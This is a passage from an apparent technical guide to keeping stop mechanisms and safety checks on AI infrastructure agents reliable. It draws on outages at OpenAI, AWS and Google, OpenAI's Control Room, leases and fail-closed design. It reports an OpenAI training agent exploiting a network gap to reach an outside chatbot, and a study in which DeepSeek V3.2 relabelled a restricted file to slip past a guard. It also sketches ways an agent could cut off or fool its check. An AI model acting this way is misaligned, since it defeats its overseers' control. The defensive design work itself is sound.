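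Operators of large shared systems already use such limits. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends that agent platforms with several customers limit each customer's use of every shared resource, including how many calls it can make to a model at once. Airbnb first set a fixed quota for each caller of its key-value store, a large shared database. It later added load shedding, which drops less important requests when capacity runs short so that more important ones, such as those for customer support or trust and safety, still get through.

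### Priority classes in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across many machines, has a built-in way to rank requests to its API server, which receives the commands that create, change and delete containers. An agent that administers a cluster and an operator who wants to delete that agent's containers both send their commands to this server. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* explains how the server keeps one group of clients from crowding out another.

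The server assigns each request to a priority level, and each level has its own limit on how many requests can run at once. Administrators set these limits as shares of the total. In an example from SoCal Linux Expo's *Kubernetes API Priority and Fairness* (2026), the server runs at most 600 requests at once and the levels have 245 shares in total. A level with five shares gets 600 × 5/245, or about 12 requests. If the server company added a level for stop orders with 20 shares, the total would rise to 265 shares and the new level would get about 45 requests.

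By default, levels can lend unused capacity to busy ones within set bounds, and the server adjusts the loans periodically. A level that may lend all its capacity could therefore have none when an emergency begins, until the next adjustment. The company should set the lendable share to zero for the level that handles stop orders.

Within a level, the server spreads clients over many queues so that one busy client rarely blocks a quiet one. Each client gets a small set of queues, called its hand, and a quiet client risks being blocked only if busy clients fill every queue in its hand. With 64 queues and hands of eight, Kubernetes puts the probability of this at 0.05% when there are four busy clients and at 36% when there are 16. With 256 queues and hands of seven, the probability with 16 busy clients is 0.07%. A configuration that protects quiet clients from one faulty agent may therefore fail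 to protect them from many.

In Kubernetes, the API server can use an admission webhook to consult an outside program before it carries out a command. Suppose the company's check is such a program, and it queries the API server to find which containers use a volume before it permits the volume's deletion. That query may have to wait for capacity held by commands that are waiting for the check. The Kubernetes documentation warns that this can cause deadlocks and suggests giving the check's query a higher priority or exempting it from the limits.

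Exemptions from the request limits need care too. The server always handles requests from one group of top-level administrators immediately, which suits a stop order. But if the company has put the agent's account in that group, the agent's flood of requests also skips the limits. In the suggested configuration, other traffic can crowd out the health checks that show whether the API server is working. An administrator can exempt them, but then hostile clients can send unlimited health checks.

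All these levels still share one server's processor and memory. Priority classes are useful and easy to add, but a request that exhausts the server's memory stops every level, so a check that must keep running when this happens needs a separate machine.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

A monitoring tool caused all of OpenAI's services to fail or degrade badly for more than four hours on 11 December 2024. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes a new telemetry service meant to collect measurements from the company's Kubernetes clusters. Its configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the cluster's API servers, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. The requests overwhelmed the API servers in most of the large clusters.

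OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster, but the problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers. The clusters' name service, which programs use to find one another, depended on those servers. Stored copies of its records kept programs working for up to 20 minutes, so the damage stayed largely hidden and the rollout continued.

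Engineers received alerts at 3:13 pm Pacific time and identified the cause at 3:16. They needed to remove the telemetry service, but removing it required the API servers, which were too overloaded to respond. They worked in parallel on shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface, and adding API server capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after engineers identified the cause.

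An order to delete an AI agent's containers would have met the same obstacle that afternoon, though nobody was trying to give one. The agent might well have kept running, because containers that have already started can largely operate without the control plane. It would probably have lost access to other services as the stored name records expired. Without a separate way to cut off its network access or credentials, its operators could have done little except wait.

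OpenAI had no emergency access for this situation and promised to build it. It also planned to make its services less dependent on the control plane, monitor cluster health during rollouts, and rehearse losing the control plane.

It is unclear whether priority classes would have prevented the lockout. An engineer writing on ahmet.im notes that OpenAI did not say whether it used them. The engineer's team ranks administrators' requests above those from programs and thinks this helps a little in such cases. A check can also cause an overload, as the telemetry service did, so the server company should cap the load its check puts on the systems the check queries, just as it caps the agents' requests to the check.

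### Capacity that is already running

Adding API servers during the outage was slow because the system the engineers were trying to change was barely responding. Amazon tries to avoid needing such changes. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, calls a system statically stable if everything that worked before a dependency failed keeps working, without the system having to launch or reconfigure anything. The system may miss updates until the dependency recovers.

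The check mainly needs spare capacity. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a workload that needs six virtual machines and runs across three availability zones, which are groups of data centres built to fail independently. The operator runs three machines in each zone, so that six remain if one zone fails. Running nine machines costs 50% more than running six.

Cloud customers often use automatic scaling instead, which starts machines when load rises. AWS considers it suitable for load changes over minutes to tens of minutes. The remaining machines may be overwhelmed before a new one starts. Launching a machine also requires the cloud's control plane, which is more complex than the systems that keep existing machines running and so more likely to fail. A stop order with a 60-second limit therefore can't depend on a new machine starting in time. If the server company's check needs two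 machines at full load, the company should keep one running in each of three zones, so that two remain if one zone fails.

A request to the check is also more likely to hit a fault if it depends on several services in a row. Amazon considers partial failures that automatic health checks do not detect, so that traffic keeps flowing to a broken zone. If each service spreads its requests evenly over three zones and one is broken, a request that needs *N* services in a row avoids the broken zone with probability (2/3)^*N*. A deletion request that passes through a proxy, a decision point and a backup catalogue would avoid it only 30% of the time. If each zone had its own copy of all three services and kept requests inside the zone, the figure would be 67%, but the company would have to maintain three copies of each service.

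Static stability also requires local copies of data, which go out of date. A decision point with its own list of signatories can keep checking approvals when the central directory is down, but it might accept a signature from somebody who lost the right to sign an hour ago. There is usually also a limit to how long a system can run this way. Google Cloud (2019) reports that its network was designed to keep running without its control plane, and did so for several minutes on 2 June 2019 before routes between some locations disappeared. Google decided to lengthen that period. The server company should compare how long its check can run on stored data with how long its repairs take.

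### A separate network path

The same Google outage shows how repairs slow down when the repair tools share a congested network. The failure began at 11:45 and Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes, but they did not establish the cause until 13:01. Their debugging tools were competing with all other traffic for the remaining capacity. Google's backup plans, which included sending engineers to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less critical traffic, also took time to carry out.

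Amazon went further and put its monitoring on a separate internal network. AWS (2021) describes how this setup failed on 7 December 2021. Devices scaled well beyond normal needs connected the internal network to the main one. At 7:30 am, an automated activity on the main network triggered a surge of connections from programs on the internal one. The devices slowed down, the programs tried to connect again, and the retries kept the devices congested. The programs were supposed to wait longer between attempts, but a hidden bug prevented this.

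AWS's operators lost their real-time monitoring data almost immediately and had to work from logs. The tools for deploying fixes were on the internal network too. The devices connecting the networks did not fully recover until 2:22 pm. Many customers' applications kept running because the networks were separate, but the monitoring data still had to cross those devices. The server company should look for a similar connection point between its agent and its check, and have at least one stop mechanism whose messages do not pass through it.

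*Monitoring reliably at scale* (Allawala) describes a similar dependency, which Airbnb's engineers found before an outage exposed it. Their monitoring ran on the same clusters as the applications it monitored, and on the same service mesh, the layer of proxies that carries traffic between a company's programs. A mesh failure could therefore have blocked the measurements engineers needed to diagnose it. Airbnb also sends far more monitoring data than business traffic, so a surge of monitoring data could have slowed the website.

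Airbnb's engineers moved monitoring to dedicated Kubernetes clusters and built a separate entry point for its traffic outside the mesh. The company's Cloud team, which also runs the production clusters, still administers the monitoring clusters, because the work demands deep expertise and constant maintenance and the small monitoring team was not eager to take it on. The two teams agreed to make only one major change at a time and to try it on less important clusters first.

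Airbnb uses a second, smaller set of monitoring servers to monitor the first. The second set has a dead man's switch: it continuously sends a signal to an outside cloud service, which alerts the engineer on duty if the signal stops. A check on an AI agent needs something similar, because a crashed stop service looks the same from outside as an idle one.

Allawala reports no figures on how much more reliable the new arrangement is. The arrangement would also protect less well against a hostile agent than against an overload, because the Cloud team's accounts have access to both sets of clusters. An agent that obtained one of those accounts could switch off both the applications and the monitoring.

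### The price of monitoring

For a simple rule, the reserved capacity may be one extra machine, but a check that has to interpret what a model is doing needs much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, varying substantially between workloads.

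For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers every use of the more capable Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute this monitored work uses. If the share were half, the 20% overhead would add 10% to the company's inference bill. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

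The 20% measures what the monitor consumes, and an operator has to reserve more than that to keep it working when demand rises. In OpenAI's system, classifiers that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces. They escalate anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power, so misbehaviour increases the demand for monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifiers use 10% as much computing power as the run they monitor, a full investigation uses ten times as much as the run, and 1% of runs need one. The average overhead is then 20%. If 10% of runs need a full investigation, the overhead rises to 110%, and a monitor with capacity only for the average falls behind.

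Staff attention can run out in the same way. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Too many alarms to review would therefore lead to more pauses, as long as the teams still follow the rule when hundreds of runs are waiting.

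## What should happen when the check cannot be reached?

Separating a check from an AI system puts a network between them, and networks lose and delay messages. Eventually the enforcement point will request a verdict and receive no response. Its designers must decide in advance what it does when that happens, because no person can step in during the few seconds before the agent's request times out.

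At the server company, the proxy is holding a deletion request and has sent a description of it to the decision point. Five seconds later, it has received no answer. The decision point may have crashed, a congested network may be delaying its answer, an attacker may be blocking the messages, or the agent may have cut the connection while repairing a router. The proxy cannot distinguish these cases, and waiting longer helps only if the cause is delay. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson based a well-known impossibility proof on this problem in 1985. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, a program cannot distinguish another program that has stopped from one that is slow.

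Interference matters more for a safety check than for most services, because if the proxy treats a missing response as permission, anything that can stop the check from responding can obtain permission.

### Refusing, allowing or restricting

An enforcement point fails closed if it refuses actions when the check gives no answer, and fails open if it allows them. It can also fall back to a restricted mode that allows only a short list of actions. The table applies each response to the server company's agent.

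| Response to silence | If the check has crashed | If the agent or an attacker caused the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | The agent's work waits, and disks may fill up | The agent gains nothing and loses the ability to act |
| Fail open | Maintenance continues, with nobody checking deletions | The agent can delete anything |
| Restricted mode (updates and moves, but no deletions) | Most maintenance continues | The agent can still do whatever is on the list, including anything the company wrongly judged harmless |

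Failing closed on a narrow rule, such as the one on deletions, can cause very little disruption because the agent can continue its other work. But the stop rule covers everything the agent does, so failing closed on it means halting the agent completely, in case someone has ordered a stop that never arrived.

A restricted mode works only if the enforcement point can apply its list of allowed actions without help from the check. The company has to store the list there beforehand and include only actions that need no fresh facts. These can be hard to identify. For example, moving a volume to another machine destroys data if it overwrites an older volume of the same name, so whether the move is reversible depends on what the other machine holds at the time. The company could also limit the restricted mode to an hour, after which the proxy refuses everything, to prevent an attacker from keeping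 the agent under the weaker rules indefinitely.

When the check cannot be reached, the agent's requests should be refused, but orders to stop the agent should still go through. Suppose operators stop the agent by revoking its credentials, and the service that revokes them needs the check's approval first. If the check is down and that service fails closed, it rejects the revocation and the agent keeps its access. The enforcement point should therefore accept a signed stop order directly from an operator, without contacting any other system.

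### Heartbeats, watchdogs and leases

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The receiver assumes a failure after a set number of missed messages in a row, and this number determines how often it raises false alarms. If the check sends a heartbeat every five seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random, two in a row will go missing about every 14 hours, but three in a row only about once every two months. Waiting for the third delays the detection of a real failure by five seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms will be more frequent than calculated here.

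A heartbeat sent by a small separate routine can continue for days after the decision code hangs. It is better for the decision point to send a heartbeat only after it has judged a test request correctly.

A watchdog timer acts when a signal stops, instead of just reporting the loss. It is a counter, usually in hardware, that runs down to zero and then takes a fixed action, such as restarting a machine or cutting its power. Working software keeps resetting the counter before it reaches zero. The monitoring chip in the carmakers' E-Gas design is an elaborate watchdog, since it resets only after correct answers. A watchdog gives little protection on a machine that the agent administers, because the agent can reset it too. For the stop rule, the resetting signal has to come from the check, and the agent must have no access to the timer.

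A lease is a permission that expires unless it is renewed. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for shared file systems, where a server lets another computer rely on a local copy of a file for a limited term. If that computer crashes, the server only has to wait for the term to end before changing the file. The server company can use the same method for its agent. A gateway on a separate machine passes the agent's commands only while the gateway holds an unexpired lease from the stop service. The service renews the lease every few seconds and stops the agent by letting the lease expire.

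The main advantage of a lease over a stop message is that the agent stops when no message arrives. An attacker can keep the agent running by blocking a stop message, but not by blocking lease renewals. The company can use both, so that a message stops the agent quickly in most cases and the lease guarantees a limit on how long it runs if the message is lost.

The gateway should start the countdown when it sends the renewal request, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise a reply that takes 20 seconds to arrive extends the lease by 20 seconds, and anyone who can delay messages can keep the agent running.

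### How long a stop can take

Let the operator's order reach the stop service at time zero. The service may have renewed the lease an instant earlier, so the remaining lease can be as long as the full term, *L*. The gateway's clock may be slow, in which case it treats the lease as valid for up to *ε* seconds too long. Just before the lease runs out on that clock, the gateway may pass one last command, which takes up to *A* seconds to finish. The longest possible time to stop is therefore

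*T* = *L* + *ε* + *A*

With a lease of 30 seconds, a clock error of one second and a longest action of 20 seconds, the agent stops within 51 seconds. The 60-second rule leaves nine seconds for the operator's order to reach the stop service.

| Lease | Clock error | Longest action | Worst case | Within 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1 s | 20 s | 51 s | Yes |
| 30 s | 1 s | 45 s | 76 s | No |
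| 10 s | 1 s | 45 s | 56 s | Yes, with four seconds to spare |
| 10 s | 1 s | 600 s | 611 s | No |

No lease is short enough for the last row, in which the agent copies a large volume for ten minutes. The company could have the storage service copy the volume in 20-second pieces and check the lease before each one. If the company cannot split up an action like this, it should admit that the rule does not cover that action.

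Clock error is usually the easiest term to reduce. An ordinary computer clock gains or loses a few seconds a day, which amounts to a few milliseconds over a 30-second countdown. A countdown is safer than a lease that ends at a set time of day, because the error in the latter can be much larger. The gateway's clock may disagree with the stop service's clock by any amount, especially if the agent maintains the time service.

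A program can also pause between checking the lease and sending the command, for example while its host moves it to another machine. The pause counts towards *A* and has no fixed upper limit, so the service that carries out the command should reject it if it arrives late. The storage service can do this for deletions because the signed permission contains an expiry time. A permission valid for 60 seconds would suit the deletion rule by itself but break the stop rule. If the decision point issues one just before a stop order, the storage service could begin the deletion almost a minute later. The company should shorten the permission's life to 30 seconds, like the lease.

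Shorter leases stop the agent sooner but make it more sensitive to network faults. If the gateway renews a 30-second lease every ten seconds, about 20 seconds remain when each renewal is due, so the stop service can be unreachable for that long without interrupting work. With a ten-second lease renewed every four seconds, the margin is six seconds. A company that allows its agent long, uninterruptible actions therefore has to accept more frequent interruptions from harmless network faults.

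### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built a stop service that uses a similar timed permission for the output of its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all research workloads that run models, including training, evaluation and data processing. The company presented it on 9 November 2026, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports. It works as follows:

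1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. If the job involves agents, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on the company's processors. One job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs.
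3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation, and only then generates the output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room receives a termination order with the identifier and records the job as terminated.
5. From then on, every engine refuses the job's requests, whichever model they are for.
6. If Control Room is down, the engines refuse requests from all jobs until it is working again.

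The fourth and fifth steps take up to 35 seconds. The engines handle so many requests that OpenAI had to add a cache of recent authorisations, and an engine can keep using a cached authorisation for a short time after Control Room has withdrawn it. The cached authorisation is in effect a lease. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero, according to Raj. It could get close by sending each termination to the engines immediately, but a lost message would leave an engine with its cached authorisation, so the guaranteed maximum delay would still depend on how long an engine may use that authorisation without renewing it.

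OpenAI put the stop function in its inference code. Many agent frameworks put it in the code of each job, but OpenAI decided against this because researchers and teams write that code themselves and change it often, which would make critical protections there unreliable. The company has only a few versions of its inference code and deploys them centrally. Every request for model output has to pass through one of them, so a job with broken code cannot avoid the check by accident.

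An engine without the check would defeat the system. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously uses ordinary programs and AI agents to search for engines that someone has started, by accident or on purpose, without Control Room or with the connection disabled. Identifiers must also be hard to misuse, so that a terminated job cannot obtain a new one or borrow one from another job.

Because the engines fail closed, they do not need to determine why Control Room is unreachable. They respond the same way to a software bug and to sabotage, so an attacker who takes the service down also stops the models. When OpenAI announced the system, this behaviour was active for all research jobs on its frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to its other research within days. However, a single faulty release of Control Room could halt all of that research at once.

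### What a halt to model output leaves running

Control Room stops the model but not necessarily the program around it. The technology news site CIOL points out that the research process may keep running after it loses authorisation, although it gets no more output from the model. Cutting off that output prevents the model from making new decisions. But a script that the model started an hour earlier can run without further output, and the stop does not reverse messages already sent or files already deleted. The server company would therefore also need to let the agent's infrastructure credentials expire and search its servers for processes and scheduled jobs the agent had left behind.

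The 35 seconds also begin only when Control Room receives the order. The full delay is the total time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do, and stop. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request, according to CIOL, and a person began reviewing it about three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

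A faster way to stop the agent would hardly have shortened that incident, since nearly all of the delay came from deciding to stop it. If staff had applied OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts and could have used Control Room, the agent would have lost its model about 43 minutes after the request. Detection and review would still have taken more than 98% of that time. An operator that wants faster stops should first decide which alerts stop a job without human review, and accept that false alarms will end some good runs.

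OpenAI is the only source for the 35-second figure. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job. The system covers only research. OpenAI's products run on separate infrastructure. The company says it can already withdraw models quickly there, but Diario TI notes that it does not say how quickly.

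### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google drew the opposite conclusion after its own checking service, Service Control, crashed in every region on 12 June 2025. Service Control checks that each request to a Google Cloud interface is authorised and complies with policies such as the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

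On 29 May, Google had added a new kind of quota check to the service. The code did not handle missing values properly. Google released it one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the service's database, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The staged release did not help because the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once.

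Requests that depended on the check returned errors, so Google Cloud had in effect failed closed. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Google had built an off-switch for the new check and finished rolling it out everywhere 40 minutes after the incident began. This restored service by letting requests through without the check. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which quotes Google's preliminary analysis, describes this step as bypassing the offending quota check.

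Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, one of the largest regions. As copies of Service Control restarted there, they all read from the same database and overloaded it. They should have retried at random, increasing intervals. Lease renewals can cause the same problem. If 10,000 gateways lose contact with a stop service and all request renewals the moment it returns, they may bring it down again, even if it has reserved capacity for normal demand. The gateways should spread their attempts over time, although the agents behind them will then wait a little longer.

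The failure affected new requests more than programs that were already running. BTW Media's *one policy every region* reports that the main failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources, but many products returned errors to outside callers. One was Identity and Access Management, which controls who may use what. As in OpenAI's outage of December 2024, an AI agent that was already running might have kept working while its operators failed to stop it. When a check that only examines new requests fails, it doesn't stop work in progress and may block the requests needed to stop that work.

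Among its remedies, Google promised to spread changes to global data gradually and to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests still get through if one check breaks. Failing open is sensible for a quota. If the check is missing for an hour, some customers may use more than their share, but Google can correct this afterwards. Failing open would be reckless for authorisation, where a missing check could let a stranger read a customer's files. Google's report does not specify which checks will fail open, but splitting the service at least lets Google treat them differently. That was difficult while a fault in the quota code could crash the whole program.

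### What failing closed costs

A check that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 8.8 hours a year. If it fails closed, the work that depends on it can stop for that long. The downtime is 88 hours at 99% availability and 53 minutes at 99.99%. A deletion that needs the proxy, the decision point and the backup catalogue is blocked whenever any one of them is down, which comes to about 26 hours a year if each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently.

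How much work the company loses also depends on how long each interruption lasts. A lease with a 20-second margin lets the agent keep working through a ten-second interruption. If all 8.8 hours consisted of such short, well-spaced interruptions, the agent would lose no time, but a single 8.8-hour outage would stop it for almost the whole period.

The company can compare this loss with the expected damage from failing open. Let *c* be the cost of an hour's halted work, *D* the damage from a forbidden action, and *p* the probability that an unchecked agent causes that damage in an hour when the check is silent. Failing closed is cheaper when

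*p* × *D* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour without maintenance costs the server company $2,000 and losing its order records would cost $10 million. The two choices have the same expected cost if *p* is one in 5,000. An engineer might observe that the agent attempts a disastrous deletion in only one hour out of a million, calculate the expected damage as $10 an hour, and conclude that the check should fail open.

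The rate from ordinary hours is the wrong one to use for an hour when the check can't be reached, because somebody may have cut off the check in order to delete the records. If that explains even one such hour in a hundred, the expected damage is $100,000 an hour and failing closed is much cheaper. The probability is hard to estimate, but the company can usually tell whether the agent, or someone who controls it, can cut off the check. If either can, a rule against irreversible harm should fail closed.

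Failing open is the better choice when a wrong approval is easy to correct and nobody gains much by making the check unreachable, as with a limit on how many status reports the agent may write each day. A restricted mode suits work that the company can divide into harmless and dangerous actions with some confidence. The company chooses a response for each rule, so one agent may work under all three at once.

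The company can also make outages of the check rarer by running two copies that fail independently. If each is available 99.9% of the time, both would be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But separate deployments may not fail independently. In Google's outage, one policy change crashed Service Control in every region, even though each region had its own deployment.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

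Failing closed is safe only if the system is safe once it stops. For example, a drone that loses its flight controller falls, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave half the records on each machine, with neither copy usable. Such systems need something to take over when they stop.

Lui Sha described a way to do this, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system as long as it behaves well, but nobody can fully verify it. A simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify, stands by. The decision logic monitors the state of the system and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

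The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Let *S* be the set of safe states and *R* the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside *S*. The decision logic must hand over control before the system leaves *R*, because waiting until it is about to leave *S* is too late. For example, a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is still in *S*, but it is outside *R* because its brakes cannot stop it in time. When linear equations describe a system well, engineers can calculate a suitable *R* as an ellipsoid, the set of states *x* with *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1. Here *x* is how far each variable is from its target value, and the matrix *P* comes from the equations of the system under the simple controller.

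The server company can apply the same idea to a disk without using matrices. Customers' programs keep writing after the agent stops, and a full disk would bring them down, so the company writes a small program that can only pause non-essential jobs. Suppose the disk fills by at most 2 GB a minute and the program needs up to five minutes to pause the jobs. It then needs at least 10 GB of free space when it takes over. Stopping the agent can take another minute, and the decision logic reads the free space only once a minute. These two delays can use up another 4 GB, so the decision logic should begin the handover when free space falls to 14 GB.

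The decision logic always leaves enough free disk space for the small program to cope, so the agent's lease can expire at any moment without causing a crash. Jobs still pause when the check is unreachable, but the company no longer has to weigh the danger of an uncontrolled agent against the danger of a sudden stop.

For the database, the equivalent of staying inside *R* is keeping the original copy complete and in use until the new one is ready. An interrupted move then wastes some disk space but loses no records. Other tasks have no such clear boundary. If an agent is negotiating with a supplier by email, nobody can calculate the set of states from which a simple program could safely finish the conversation, so the best fallback is probably to hand the correspondence to a person.

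The simple controller that pauses jobs becomes part of the trusted computing base, so it needs the same separation as the check. If the agent can edit the controller, it can leave instructions there that run after the agent's lease has expired. The controller also needs to work without the service whose failure triggers it. The company should include the handover in its stop drills.

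## Where does the check get its facts, and which rules can it enforce?

The handover at 14 GB works only if the decision logic has an accurate figure for free disk space. If that figure comes from a monitoring program that the agent maintains, and the program has been stuck at 30 GB since yesterday, the disk will fill up without a handover. A check with its own machines, credentials and capacity can still give wrong verdicts if the agent supplies its facts. Even with perfect facts, a check can't enforce some rules by watching an agent and stopping it.

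### Reported facts and observed facts

The server company's deletion rule depends on whether a backup exists. The decision point could learn this in several ways.

| Source of the fact | How it can be wrong | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's request | The agent is mistaken or lying | None |
| A catalogue entry sent by backup software on the agent's servers | The software copied an empty folder and reported success, or the agent sent the entry itself | None |
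| A listing that the check reads from the backup store | The file exists but is damaged | One query per request and a read-only login |
| A test in which the check restores the backup and compares it with the volume | The backup changes after the test | Minutes or hours, and spare disk space |

The catalogue entry is the easiest to overrate, because the catalogue runs on a separate machine under separate administrators even though its contents come from the agent's side.

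In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider distinguishes two requirements for a monitor. The monitored system must not be able to alter the monitor's rules or memory, and the monitor's input must correctly and completely reflect what the system does. Isolation addresses the first requirement but does not guarantee the second.

A refinery's safety system has separate sensors to meet the second requirement. The server company can do the equivalent by giving the check its own read-only login to the backup store.

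The check can accept an agent's report without confirmation if the report would make its verdict stricter. For example, if the agent reports that a backup is damaged, the check can refuse the deletion at once, since a false report would only delay the deletion. A report that would make the verdict more lenient needs independent confirmation.

### A guard that trusted a label

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested what models do when they can change a fact that their guard relies on. In a simulated office workflow, a planning agent at organisation Alpha holds a restricted file. It can give the work to a specialist at Alpha or to a more highly rewarded one at organisation Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorised sanitisation.

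Each file had an original restriction, which ordinary operations could not change, and a visible label showing its current permission. In a quarter of the episodes, an ordinary operation such as relabelling could change the label to "allowed" while the original restriction stayed in force. The local guard checked the label, while the provenance guard checked the original restriction and any recorded event with the authority to lift it.

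| Result over 384 episodes per guard | Local guard | Provenance guard |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted file reached Beta | 22 | 0 |
| Guard blocked at least one attempt | 32 | 51 |
| Agent completed the task without a violation after a block | 22 of 32 | 44 of 51 |
| Agent broke the rule after a block | 8 of 32 | 0 of 51 |

All 22 violations occurred in the 96 episodes where an ordinary operation could change the label. In one of these episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the current policy blocked the transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. The local guard worked as designed when it allowed the transfer, because the new label permitted it. The provenance guard refused such transfers but could permit them after an authorised sanitisation, so it did not have to ban all external work.

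Agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 episodes under the provenance guard and 46 under the local guard, so the provenance guard did not improve their behavior. A detailed written rule with no guard also produced no violations, because no model attempted one. The written rule works only if the models follow it, while the provenance guard works even when they don't, provided nobody can alter the record of origin.

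The 22 violations do not show how often this would happen in practice, because Abdullah X built the loophole into the simulation and told agents under the local guard that the guard checked the visible policy. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations and Mistral Small 4 the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Although the study is about multi-agent safety, only one model made decisions in each of these episodes.

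Suppose the server company exempts volumes labelled "scratch" from its deletion rule, and the agent is allowed to edit labels. The agent can then exempt the order records by relabelling them. To prevent this, the decision point should keep its own record of each volume's purpose from its creation, and require a signature to change that record. Copies of a volume should inherit its restrictions.

### What isolation hides

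Moving a check away from a system makes the check harder to attack but can leave it with less to observe. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this tradeoff for software that detects break-ins. A detector on the monitored computer has an excellent view of its programs and files, but an attacker who takes over the computer can disable the detector. A detector on the network is harder to attack but has to infer what is happening on the computer from the traffic.

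Garfinkel and Rosenblum put their prototype intrusion detector, Livewire, outside a virtual machine and let it read the machine's memory through the hypervisor. An attacker inside the virtual machine could not tamper with Livewire. If Livewire crashed, the hypervisor could also pause the virtual machine until it restarted, whereas a computer with an ordinary detector would usually keep running unmonitored.

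The hypervisor exposes only hardware-level facts, such as the contents of memory pages and processor registers. But a security rule might concern running programs or open files, which exist only as patterns in that memory. Livewire interpreted these patterns using knowledge of the operating system's internal data structures. The difference between what a monitor can read and what its rules are about is called the semantic gap.

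Bridging the gap this way brings back some trust in the monitored system, because an attacker who controls the operating system can alter the structures that the detector interprets. Srivastava, Singh and Giffin argue in *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior* that a monitor needs an accurate view of the system and cannot get one by relying on information the system provides about itself. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had accepted part of this risk. They treated all data from the virtual machine as "tainted", meaning that it might mislead the detector or even be malformed in order to attack it. A compromised operating system could hide some activity from Livewire, but controls on access to the hardware would still work.

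The server company's proxy has a semantic gap too. The command it receives to delete a volume includes the volume's identifier, but not the fact that the volume holds last year's order records. The decision point therefore has to look up what the volume holds in a record that the agent cannot write to.

Isolation can also shut out checks that an operator already has. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor the agent's actions. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the EDR software out, so Cowork appeared to it as a single opaque process.

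Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may not help at all with some attacks. For example, if a tool returns text with hidden instructions and the agent then sends data to an attacker, the log records a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

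An operator could put a small sensor inside the virtual machine and keep the enforcement point outside. The sensor can supply details for live alerts, but an agent that takes over the virtual machine can block or falsify its reports. The check should therefore use those reports only to make a verdict stricter.

### Between the check and the action

A fact can be true when the check observes it but false by the time the action takes effect. Suppose the server agent asks to delete a volume of old logs. The decision point finds a backup, so the deletion is reversible and needs no human approval, and it issues a signed permission valid for 30 seconds. Twenty seconds later, a nightly clean-up job removes the backup. Five seconds after that, the storage service deletes the volume, and both copies are gone even though each system followed its rules. The permission named the exact volume but did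 not guarantee that the backup would still exist.

To close this gap, the company has to tie the decision to the state on which it was based. There are two parts to this:

- The permission includes the volume's version number, which changes whenever a program writes to the volume. The storage service deletes the volume only if the number still matches, and it compares and deletes in one step that no write can interrupt. This prevents the loss of data that arrived after the backup.
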